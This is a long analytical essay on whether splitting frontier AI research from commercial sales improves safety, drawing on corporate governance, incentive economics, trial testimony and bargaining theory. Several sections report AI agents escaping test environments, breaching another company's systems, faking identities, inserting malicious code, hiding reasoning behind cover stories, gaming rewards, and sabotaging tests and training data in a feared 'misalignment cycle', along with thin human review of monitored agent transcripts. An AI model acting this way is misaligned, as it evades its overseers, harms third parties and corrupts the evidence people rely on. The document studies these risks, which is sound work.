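# Does Separating Frontier AI Research from Commercial Deployment Improve Safety?

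## What would it mean to separate frontier research from commercial deployment?

Separating frontier AI research from commercial deployment would mean that the organizations that build the most capable AI models do not also sell them. Frontier research means creating those models, including training them and testing them before release. Commercial deployment means offering a model to paying customers or the public, either directly, as with a chatbot, or inside another product. Today the same company nearly always does both. Under separation, the two activities would belong to organizations with different owners or controllers, so moving them into different departments of one company would not count. A related proposal would keep building and selling together and move only the safety work outside the company.

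### One model, from training to product

A company building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, starts by training it. For weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Later rounds of training turn this text predictor into a system that follows instructions and uses tools. The result is a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough compute (the chips and data centers needed to train and run models, usually the largest cost of frontier research) can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards.

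Testing overlaps with training. Staff measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, and try to make it misbehave. Testing is the first work that an outside laboratory can take on, because it can get access to the unreleased model, run its own tests and report back. Harm can also start during testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that fought OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control, recounts how OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

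The company also uses the model for its own work, often well before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds that the system is already performing tasks and generating value, which distinguishes internal deployment from development. A model can meet either definition even if the company never sells it.

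The internal version of a model can differ considerably from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to write experimental code or launch training runs. Customers get refusals, content filters, and metered and logged access. The work of internal models also feeds into their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. Because the users are the company's own researchers, there is no natural handover at this stage. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for those systems' whole service life.

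Laws differ on whether internal use counts as deployment. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, explicitly cover internal use but do not define trigger words such as "extensively". They report that a proposed US federal law would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the European Union's position as an open question.

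The next stage is release. The decision to release a model belongs to whoever holds the control right, which is the power to make such decisions through ownership or contract. In an ordinary company, management holds that right, under the board. In the United States, the government has recently been involved too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Release is the obvious point for a handover, since the builder can pass the model to another firm, which then finds the customers.

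The way the builder passes the model to the seller affects how much control the builder keeps over the last stage, product operation, which includes running the servers, watching for misuse, fixing faults and perhaps withdrawing the model. The builder can switch the model off if the seller only forwards customers' requests to the builder's machines, but if the seller has its own copy of the weights, the builder has to rely on a contract, to the extent that a court will enforce it.

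If the line between research and deployment is drawn at release, training, most testing and all of the developer's internal deployment count as research. A research organization with no customers could still run its strongest model on its own servers, with few safeguards and broad permissions.

### Four forms of separation

The proposals come in four main forms, which differ in who owns the model, who pays, who decides on release, and what links remain between research and deployment.

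| Form | Who owns the model | Who pays | Who decides on release | What still connects the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spin-off funded by a product company | The spin-off, unless the funding contract assigns results to the funder | The product company, as investor or customer | The spin-off's board, within the rights the funder has negotiated | Money, compute, former colleagues, often a license |
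| Research nonprofit that licenses to product firms | The nonprofit | Licensees, donors, possibly governments | The nonprofit decides whether to license; the product firm decides what to launch, within the license | License terms, fees, compute, data from use |
| Independent safety laboratory | The developer | Governments, donors, or developers as customers | The developer, unless law or contract gives the laboratory a veto | Access to models and test data, fees, staff who change jobs |
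| Split required by law | Normally the research organization | Investors, license fees or public money, as the law allows | The researcher, the seller or a regulator, as the law assigns it | Only the dealings the law permits |

A spin-off is a new organization that grows out of part of an existing one, by agreement or because staff leave. DeepMind's unsuccessful plan to gain independence from Google would have created one. A newer venture loosely fits the definition. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most senior engineers, were leaving to start an independent company for discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor and the cloud partner, and the two companies will collaborate on a research framework. The new company may never train a frontier model, but its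 ties to Google are typical of a spin-off, in which the new organization has its own board and the old one supplies money and computing power.

In the nonprofit form, a nonprofit owns the model and licenses it to product firms. OpenAI's license to Microsoft is the nearest real case, though an imperfect one, because OpenAI already had a for-profit arm and sold access to its models itself. The form depends heavily on the wording of the license. If the nonprofit can refuse to license a new model but has no say over how firms use the previous one, it controls only part of the release decision.

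An independent safety laboratory studies or tests frontier models without belonging to a company that builds them. This separates checking models from building them, while the builders continue to sell them. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments fund companies that design, test and certify safeguards but never develop advanced AI themselves. Existing laboratories have had to find other funding. Apollo Research (2026), the laboratory behind *AI Behind Closed Doors*, announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a for-profit company with a public mission, and that a separate team would build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. It said that a nonprofit could hardly meet the growing demand for its research and testing. That may well be right, but it means that a laboratory independent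 of the developers' ownership now has commercial interests of its own. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, a report in The Information, describes a standards body that the three companies are planning without government oversight. It would fit the definition even less well, since the developers themselves are setting it up.

The fourth form is a split required by law, which doesn't need the company's consent. Some antimonopoly writers want such a split for reasons of competition, and a legislature could require one for safety. It would have to classify each stage as research or commercial deployment. Internal deployment would be hard to classify, because a ban on research organizations selling models wouldn't cover it, while a ban on their using models would stop much of the research.

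### Walls and boards inside one company

The leading developers have mostly chosen a milder arrangement, a special body inside or above the company. OpenAI's is the most elaborate. Its business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the arrangement took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety across the group. The committee can also halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain's account of the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

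OpenAI's research and sales both sit in the company, which the Foundation controls, so the arrangement only looks like structural separation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also called the Foundation's and the company's boards "virtually identical"; the one exception was Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who sat only on the Foundation's. The Foundation has since added a second director who is only an observer on the company's board, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and put him on the committee.

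Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it too does both the research and the selling. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and generally elect a majority of the directors. A separate share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

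Google's corporate structure has no comparable body, and recent changes have brought its research and product work closer together. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Google's chief executive. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the legal forms of eight developers. Six of them (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are ordinary for-profit businesses or parts of one, and the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had been a benefit corporation under Nevada law but quietly dropped that status in May 2024.

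The evidence is mixed on whether the special bodies work. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, finds that all three resolve tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal form. That seems a little too strong, since Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had held up others. But Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight. A delay also costs a company fairly little. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic has since raised a record $81.3 billion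 in its stock market listing (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, CBS News, 2026), so many more shareholders would now bear such a cost.

An internal board can hold a real control right without any change of ownership, but it gets its information and staff from the business it is supposed to restrain. Structural separation is meant to remove that dependence, though a funding contract can easily bring it back.

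### The claim, and what would count as safer

The case for separation rests on the claim that an organization that does not depend on sales will take more care. OpenAI's founders believed a version of this. The Future of Life Institute quotes their original reason for choosing a nonprofit, which was to develop safe and beneficial AI "while remaining unencumbered by profit incentives". *Independent AGI Safety Companies* applies the same reasoning to safety teams, arguing that commercial or geopolitical pressure can push them to compromise on safeguards. Geopolitical pressure weakens the case for separation, because a company that gives up its customers can still be in a race between countries.

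Whether the claim holds depends on four things, the first of which is incentives. A research organization that sells nothing has one less reason to hurry, but it may still want to be first or have a funder's deadlines to meet. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI faster, and that kind of race depends on internal deployment. If most of the pressure to hurry comes from that race, ending sales will not change much.

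The second is bargaining power. Frontier research is very expensive (Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for compute alone at roughly $800 billion), and a research organization without product revenue has to get the money from someone else. Its right to refuse a release means little if whoever wanted the release can cut off its chips.

Separation also divides knowledge about the model. The builder knows how it trained the model and what the tests found, while the seller sees how customers use it and what goes wrong. Separate organizations need a contract specifying what each must tell the other and how quickly, while a single company can combine this information internally, though it often fails to.

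The last is capability leakage, in which dangerous abilities, or the knowledge and files needed to reproduce them, spread beyond the organization that developed them. Licensing a model by handing over its weights creates another copy that could be stolen, and a spin-off can create another organization that knows how to build such models.

A nonprofit that runs every copy of its model itself limits leakage and learns more about how people use the model, but it also needs far more compute, so it depends more on its compute suppliers.

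The simplest measure of "safer" is fewer or less severe harms, from accidents or misuse, at every stage from training onward. It is also the hardest to use, because the worst harms are rare and no one can observe how the last five years would have gone under a different arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

So any comparison has to rest partly on the quality of release decisions. A decision is better founded if the people making it had good evidence about the model and were free to act on it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of what good evidence includes. It reports a survey on what developers should do, sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let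 third parties audit their models. The survey is old for this field, and it recorded what experts recommended, not whether the practices prevent harm. Still, an arrangement that led to less risk assessment, testing and auditing would need some other large advantage to count as an improvement.

The remaining test is whether someone can halt a training run, an internal use, a release or a product already in customers' hands, and can afford to do so. Formal and actual authority are most likely to differ on this test, so a record of actual refusals is better evidence than a clause in a charter.

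All three tests apply to the whole arrangement, including the seller and its competitors. The baseline is the integrated companies of 2026 with their existing boards. If a research organization becomes more careful but its former customers switch to a less careful rival, its own record will improve while the harms move to the rival.

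## How much of the risk comes from selling the models?

Separating research from sales can remove only the risks that selling creates, such as a company cutting its testing short to meet a launch date or a paying customer using the model to do harm. Risks that arise while a company trains a model, tests it or uses it for its own work would exist even if the model were never sold.

### How a reward for shipping takes time from testing

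Economists' standard explanation for why people neglect work that nobody measures is the multitask model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in a 1991 paper. In the model, an employer can't observe a worker's effort, so it bases pay on rough measures of the results. If the job has only one task, a bonus for results brings more effort, but it also makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck. If two tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for one also discourages work on the other, since every hour spent on the other is an hour of lost bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the worker will keep doing both only if an extra hour brings the same return on either. If the employer badly needs a task that it can't measure, the best bonus for the other task may be small or zero. Their example was that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will teach what the tests cover and neglect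 curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a team has ten weeks before the planned launch of an AI model to divide between safety testing and shipping (building the product and signing up customers). The team values the next week of either task at ten points minus the weeks it has already spent on that task, so each additional week is worth less to it. Without a bonus, it spends five weeks on each. Management, which can count launches and revenue but not the accidents that testing prevents, adds a bonus worth six points for each week of shipping. The team then shifts time from testing to shipping until another week of either would be worth the same. This happens at eight weeks of shipping and two of testing, when another week of shipping would be worth 10 − 8 + 6 = 8 points and another week of testing 10 − 2 = 8.

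To put a price on the lost testing, suppose also that the chance of missing a serious flaw is 32% with no testing and halves with each week of testing. Suppose each week of sales brings in $10 million and a missed flaw costs $1 billion.

| Bonus per week of shipping | Weeks of shipping | Weeks of testing | Chance of missing the flaw | Revenue | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
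| 0 points | 5 | 5 | 1% | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| 2 points | 6 | 4 | 2% | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 6 points | 8 | 2 | 8% | $80 million | $80 million | $0 |
| 10 points | 10 | 0 | 32% | $100 million | $320 million | −$220 million |

A mild bonus doesn't reduce the gain here, but a strong one eliminates it. In a real company, the bonus would include promotions, the value of employees' shares and attention from senior managers, so it may be strong even if nobody decided to make it so.

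The net result in the table includes the full billion-dollar loss. If most of that loss falls on people outside the company, as it might after a cyberattack, the company's accounts will show little besides revenue doubling from the first row to the last. Management would then have no financial reason to correct the bonus, even if it could measure testing perfectly.

Careful testing is also hard to measure. Management could offer six points for testing too, which would bring the team back to five weeks of each, but counting completed tests would reward the team for choosing easy ones. Test scores are also unreliable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers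 don't want. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence of careful work.

Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer with several workers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another, so that one worker can be paid by results and the other a plain salary. This supports separating testing from shipping, which is closer to an independent safety laboratory than to a research spin-off. But frontier research also has an easily measured task, which is raising a model's scores on capability benchmarks. A research organization without customers would still have to fit that and safety testing into the same ten weeks. If its funder rewarded better scores with six points a week, it would test for two weeks, just as the company does.

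### What former OpenAI insiders said under oath

Most of the sworn evidence about product pressure at a leading developer comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a spring 2026 trial in federal court in Oakland. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the organization's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

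Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. She testified that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products, Piedmont Exedra reported. After the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI broke up both her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that OpenAI could hardly achieve its mission without such work.

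On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of computing power, like what OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She conceded that commercial AI products need it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Whether she is right depends on the mission. People can study the risks of AI with fairly little compute, but an organization needs a lot of it to build the most capable models.

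One of Microsoft's lawyers pressed the financial point harder with David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about how nonprofits should behave. The lawyer noted that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI's business was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission that it couldn't pursue for lack of money. Schizer replied that it could have had more with a more responsible board.

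Tasha McCauley, a director of the nonprofit from 2018 to November 2023, testified mostly about oversight. She joined believing that the nonprofit's structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and in her recorded deposition she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also described growing doubts that the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

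Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made the most specific claim about a safety review. She testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about the release of GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he had to assume the facts on which he based his opinion. Murati had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive in 2023, when she feared that the company was about to fall apart.

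Campbell's account fits the multitask model best, because the work that was hardest to measure lost its teams while products grew in importance. The other testimony is more about candor than sales. A launch date gives an executive a motive to hurry past a review, but so does the wish to be first, and the head of a research institute can mislead a board too. Several people in the case had reasons to be hard on Altman. Musk and Murati run competitors of OpenAI, and Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman if he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

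One complaint was made two years before the trial, and not in response to a lawyer's questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

### Companies that sell and still hold back

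The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason not to disappoint investors, but it still held the model back for a while.

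The delay was short, though. About three weeks after it was first reported, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) adds that Anthropic was meanwhile updating its Fable and Mythos models to address criticisms, including about cost and a model that refused requests too readily. Customers often see refusals as defects, though safety engineers may see them as safeguards. The customers are sometimes right, since refusing a harmless request protects nobody. But companies receive such complaints every day and can't see the harm that refusals prevented, so they can gradually weaken safeguards without deciding to be careless.

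Sales pressure probably makes companies less careful, but nobody has shown by how much, and it comes mixed with other pressures. A researcher whom Fortune (2026) quoted in September said that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If they stopped selling models, only the commercial pressure would go away.

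### Dangers that need no customer

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe two ways a model could do great harm without ever leaving the company that built it. In one, the company unknowingly uses a scheming system, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers never intended, for its own AI research. Such a system might write research code, run experiments or even stand in for safety researchers, and it could use the access and resources that came with this work without anyone noticing.

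Their other scenario can happen even if the AI does what it is told. If AI does the research that produces better AI, one company could progress so fast that it gains enormous power before outsiders notice. Democratic institutions could then break down, gradually or abruptly. Selling the models offers some protection here, because customers, journalists and outside researchers can find out what a model on the market does. They have to rely on what the developer tells them about a model that stays inside the company, so Stix and colleagues want developers to share information about their models' capabilities, test results and safeguards with government agencies before internal use begins. They also point out that a developer may withdraw from the market to get ahead of its competitors.

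METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied how close the scheming scenario is. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR asked whether the agents working inside these companies (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards).

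METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected that limit to weaken as capabilities advance. It did not report that any such deployment had happened. Still, METR is an outside organization that had access to the models, which makes its assessment stronger evidence than a scenario, and the assessment does not depend on whether the companies had customers.

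### Handing the research to the models

The *Handoff* paper, which Apollo published in November 2026, describes the same danger in a company's daily work. It uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to AI agents, which it divides into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what work to do and what to approve. Agents already do most of the work itself. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working on research and engineering at any one time in August, and the share of its research and development work that AI leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

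Review has also been largely automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Decision-making is the least automated part. People still set the broad direction and approve costly training runs and releases, though the companies expect that no stage will need a human by 2027 or 2028.

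Pistillo and colleagues fear what they call a misalignment cycle. A company gives part of its research to an agent without knowing that the agent is misaligned. The agent influences the training of the next model, for instance by tampering with its data, so that the next model is misaligned too. The agent might also sabotage the tests that would have revealed this. Reassured by the results, the company gives the new, more capable model more responsibility than the old one had. Nobody has observed the full cycle, and Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject because of its monitoring software. But the figures on how little people review come from the developers' own reports.

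A research organization funded entirely by donations would still feel pressure to hand work over to AI agents if it wanted to stay at the frontier. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks and agents reduce nine of those weeks to almost nothing. The remaining week of human work then sets the pace, and handing over half of it doubles the speed of the whole project. The more an organization has automated, the more it gains by removing the next human check. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. This trade-off resembles the one between shipping and testing a product, since research speed is easier to see than the value of a careful review, but it doesn't involve customers.

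### Where the incidents of 2026 began

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had taken unauthorized actions several times. In the best-known case, agents being tested breached OpenAI's internal systems and the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Researchers later found that agents had built their own message board. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from their internal tests.

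The UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. All of them count as evaluation incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies responded by pausing some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

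Pistillo and colleagues attribute all of the year's serious loss-of-control incidents to internal deployment. They must be counting testing as internal deployment, since the Hugging Face break-in started in a test. If the term covers only a company's use of a model for its own work, more of the well-documented cases come from testing than from internal deployment. The distinction matters for prevention because a test of hacking ability needs a sealed environment, while an agent that does research needs real access to the company's systems. It matters less for the question of sales, since both kinds of incident happen before a customer is involved.

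None of the cases above arose in customer use, but that doesn't show that customer use is safe. Developers watch their own agents and have come under pressure to publish what they find, whereas customers may not notice when an agent misbehaves, or may prefer not to report it. The cases also leave out deliberate misuse, in which the model does what a criminal asks, and that risk usually comes entirely from external access.

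### The debate over keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026 some people inside the leading companies wanted to cut off that access for the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some favored reserving future frontier models for internal deployment, perhaps with outside access only through products for particular fields such as science and mathematics. Others questioned whether the companies should train new models at all.

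The internal-only option has a small precedent. In August Anthropic described "Model 2", which it was using heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release externally. It called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). No customer could misuse Model 2, but if the data it generates goes into training, it can shape its successors, which is the first step of the misalignment cycle.

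"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic sells models, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but the facts mostly support it. Mills traces the staff's fears to two technical problems, and both arise in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests, so it is also rewarded for cheating that goes undetected. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning than earlier ones, or write a harmless "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and a ban on sales would not have changed those tests.

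The employees' other complaint was that executives would choose profits over safety. Keeping models inside the company would help with this, because it would remove one profitable option, selling them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and noted that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. A restriction on sales would not have required that delay.

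### What a split could reach

A split could help most with the release decision. A research organization with no launch date or revenue target wouldn't have the main commercial reason to skip the kind of review Murati described, unless its funder set deadlines of its own. It would also be less exposed to customers' complaints about refusals, though the product firm would still hear them and probably press for looser safeguards.

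Misuse by customers is harder to attribute to selling the models. Somebody still sells the model after a split, but the research organization decides whether customers can get it. If it refused to license a model with dangerous hacking abilities, it would prevent some crimes. An integrated company can do something similar by limiting those abilities to trusted testers, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. The split therefore helps only to the extent that the research organization would refuse access more often than an integrated company would restrict it.

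A split would leave the research organization with the risks of escapes during testing, misaligned agents in the research process, and the hidden growth of its own power. The remedies are secure test environments, limits on what agents can access, more human review, and the dedicated board and team that Stix and colleagues recommend for overseeing internal deployment. A developer can adopt all of these whether or not it sells its models. Most of the year's well-documented incidents of agents misbehaving began during internal research and testing, and that share will probably grow as agents take over more of the research. The case for a split is therefore much stronger as a way to prevent rushed releases than as a way to prevent loss of control.

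Sales affect the earlier stages indirectly by helping to pay for them. A research organization that lost its product revenue might buy fewer chips, run fewer agents and train its next model later, which would lower all of these risks. The effect would last only until another funder replaced the lost revenue.

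## Who holds the bargaining power once research and products are split?

A research organization without customers may formally own its models and decide whether to release them, but whoever pays for its chips can often get what they want, because a funder can usually find another laboratory more easily than the laboratory can find another funder. Economists have studied such bargains since the 1990s, mostly using evidence from biotechnology. Their theory addresses innovation rather than safety, but it explains why a laboratory without money tends to lose control of its work, even when the two sides together would gain if it kept control.

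### Dividing an invention that nobody can describe yet

The central model, from Aghion and Tirole's *The Management of Innovation* (1994), has two parties, a research unit and a customer. The customer is whoever will use or sell the invention, which in AI would be the product company that funds a frontier laboratory.

In *Incitations à innover*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Aghion (2016) describes a research unit and a customer that begin by signing a contract. They can't specify an invention that doesn't exist yet, so the contract can only settle who will own it. The research unit then invests effort and the customer invests money, equipment or know-how, and neither can prove in court how much the other contributed. If the research succeeds, they bargain over the proceeds, and ownership determines the strength of each side's position. Both sides foresee this bargaining when they decide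 how much to invest.

If the customer owns the invention, the customer can use it without permission and has no reason to share the proceeds. The research unit therefore expects nothing and makes no effort. If the research unit owns the invention, the customer needs a license and the research unit needs someone to bring the product to market, so they split the value equally. Both then invest, though each invests less than it would if it could keep all the value. Zero effort is an extreme assumption, since salaried researchers also work out of curiosity and for their reputations. In practice, a research unit would withhold the extra effort that no employer can order.

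### A worked example

Suppose the invention is worth 1 and the chance of success is 0.8e + 0.8E, where e is the research unit's effort and E is the customer's. Their efforts cost e²/2 and E²/2, so each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

If the customer owns the result, each extra unit of its effort adds 0.8 to its expected income, so it invests until the next unit would cost 0.8, which happens at E = 0.8. The chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the effort costs 0.32, so the customer nets 0.32. The research unit makes no effort and nets 0.

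If the research unit owns the result and the two sides split the value, another unit of effort brings each side only 0.4, so both stop at 0.4. The chance of success is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, the same as before, but two moderate efforts cost less than one strenuous one. Each side receives half of 0.64, minus 0.08 for its effort, leaving 0.24. The total for both sides rises from 0.32 to 0.48.

The customer will still refuse this arrangement because it would lose 0.08. The research unit gains 0.24 from ownership and would pay the customer 0.08 or more in advance, but it has no cash. Promising the customer a larger share of the proceeds doesn't help, because the research unit would then work less. In this example, the customer would net 0.30 with a 75% share, and no share short of 100% gives it the 0.32 it gets as owner.

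The outcome changes with the importance of the research unit's effort, which is the first 0.8 in the formula.

| Weight of the research unit's effort | Customer nets if it owns | Customer nets if the research unit owns | Total if the customer owns | Total if the research unit owns | Owner if the research unit has no cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Customer, which is also best for the total |
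| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.48 | Customer, at a loss to the total |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.62 | Research unit, without having to pay |

A laboratory whose researchers matter enough can therefore keep its inventions even if it has no money. Aghion uses this reasoning to explain why basic research, which depends mostly on the researchers, tends to be independent, while firms do more of the applied research themselves. It is hard to say which kind of research frontier AI resembles more. A few researchers can make a great difference, but so can the compute that a funder provides, and the more compute matters, the stronger the case for the funder to own the inventions.

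### Evidence from an experiment and from biotechnology

Kusterer and Schmitz (2017), in *The management of innovation*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants. A research unit and a customer could each invest to raise the chance of an innovation, and they bargained over any revenue. As the theory predicts, ownership affected both the investments and the division of the revenue. But when the two sides could communicate, customers were less reluctant to leave ownership with a research unit that couldn't pay for it. Trust can apparently replace some of the missing cash, but I would be surprised if it replaced much of it in a deal worth billions, where the funder's directors answer to shareholders.

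*The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998), the best-known field test, covers 200 biotechnology alliances from 1980 to 1995. In each alliance one firm did the research and another, usually a drug company, financed it. Lerner and Merges counted how many of 25 control rights, such as managing clinical trials, marketing the product or shelving a project, went to the financing firm. Research firms with more money kept more of the rights, as the theory predicts.

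In regressions that Lerner and Merges published as a supplement, each additional $90 million or so of shareholders' equity in the research firm was associated with roughly one fewer right for the financing firm. The estimate is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is small for a typical firm. Even Repligen, which was considerably richer than most firms in the sample, had total assets of only $41 million. The regression also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the number of rights.

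Two of their case studies show more clearly how a firm's finances affect its bargaining power. When the drug-delivery firm ALZA negotiated with the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy in 1978, it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes and the power to block alliances with anyone else. ImmuLogic, which developed allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran low on money, so it sold shares to the public first, in May 1991. That December it signed an alliance that gave it an equal role in planning US marketing.

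ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions, and in 1981 the frustrated drug company agreed to end the alliance and sell back its shares. Formal control over researchers does not guarantee their cooperation, so even a poor laboratory has some bargaining power.

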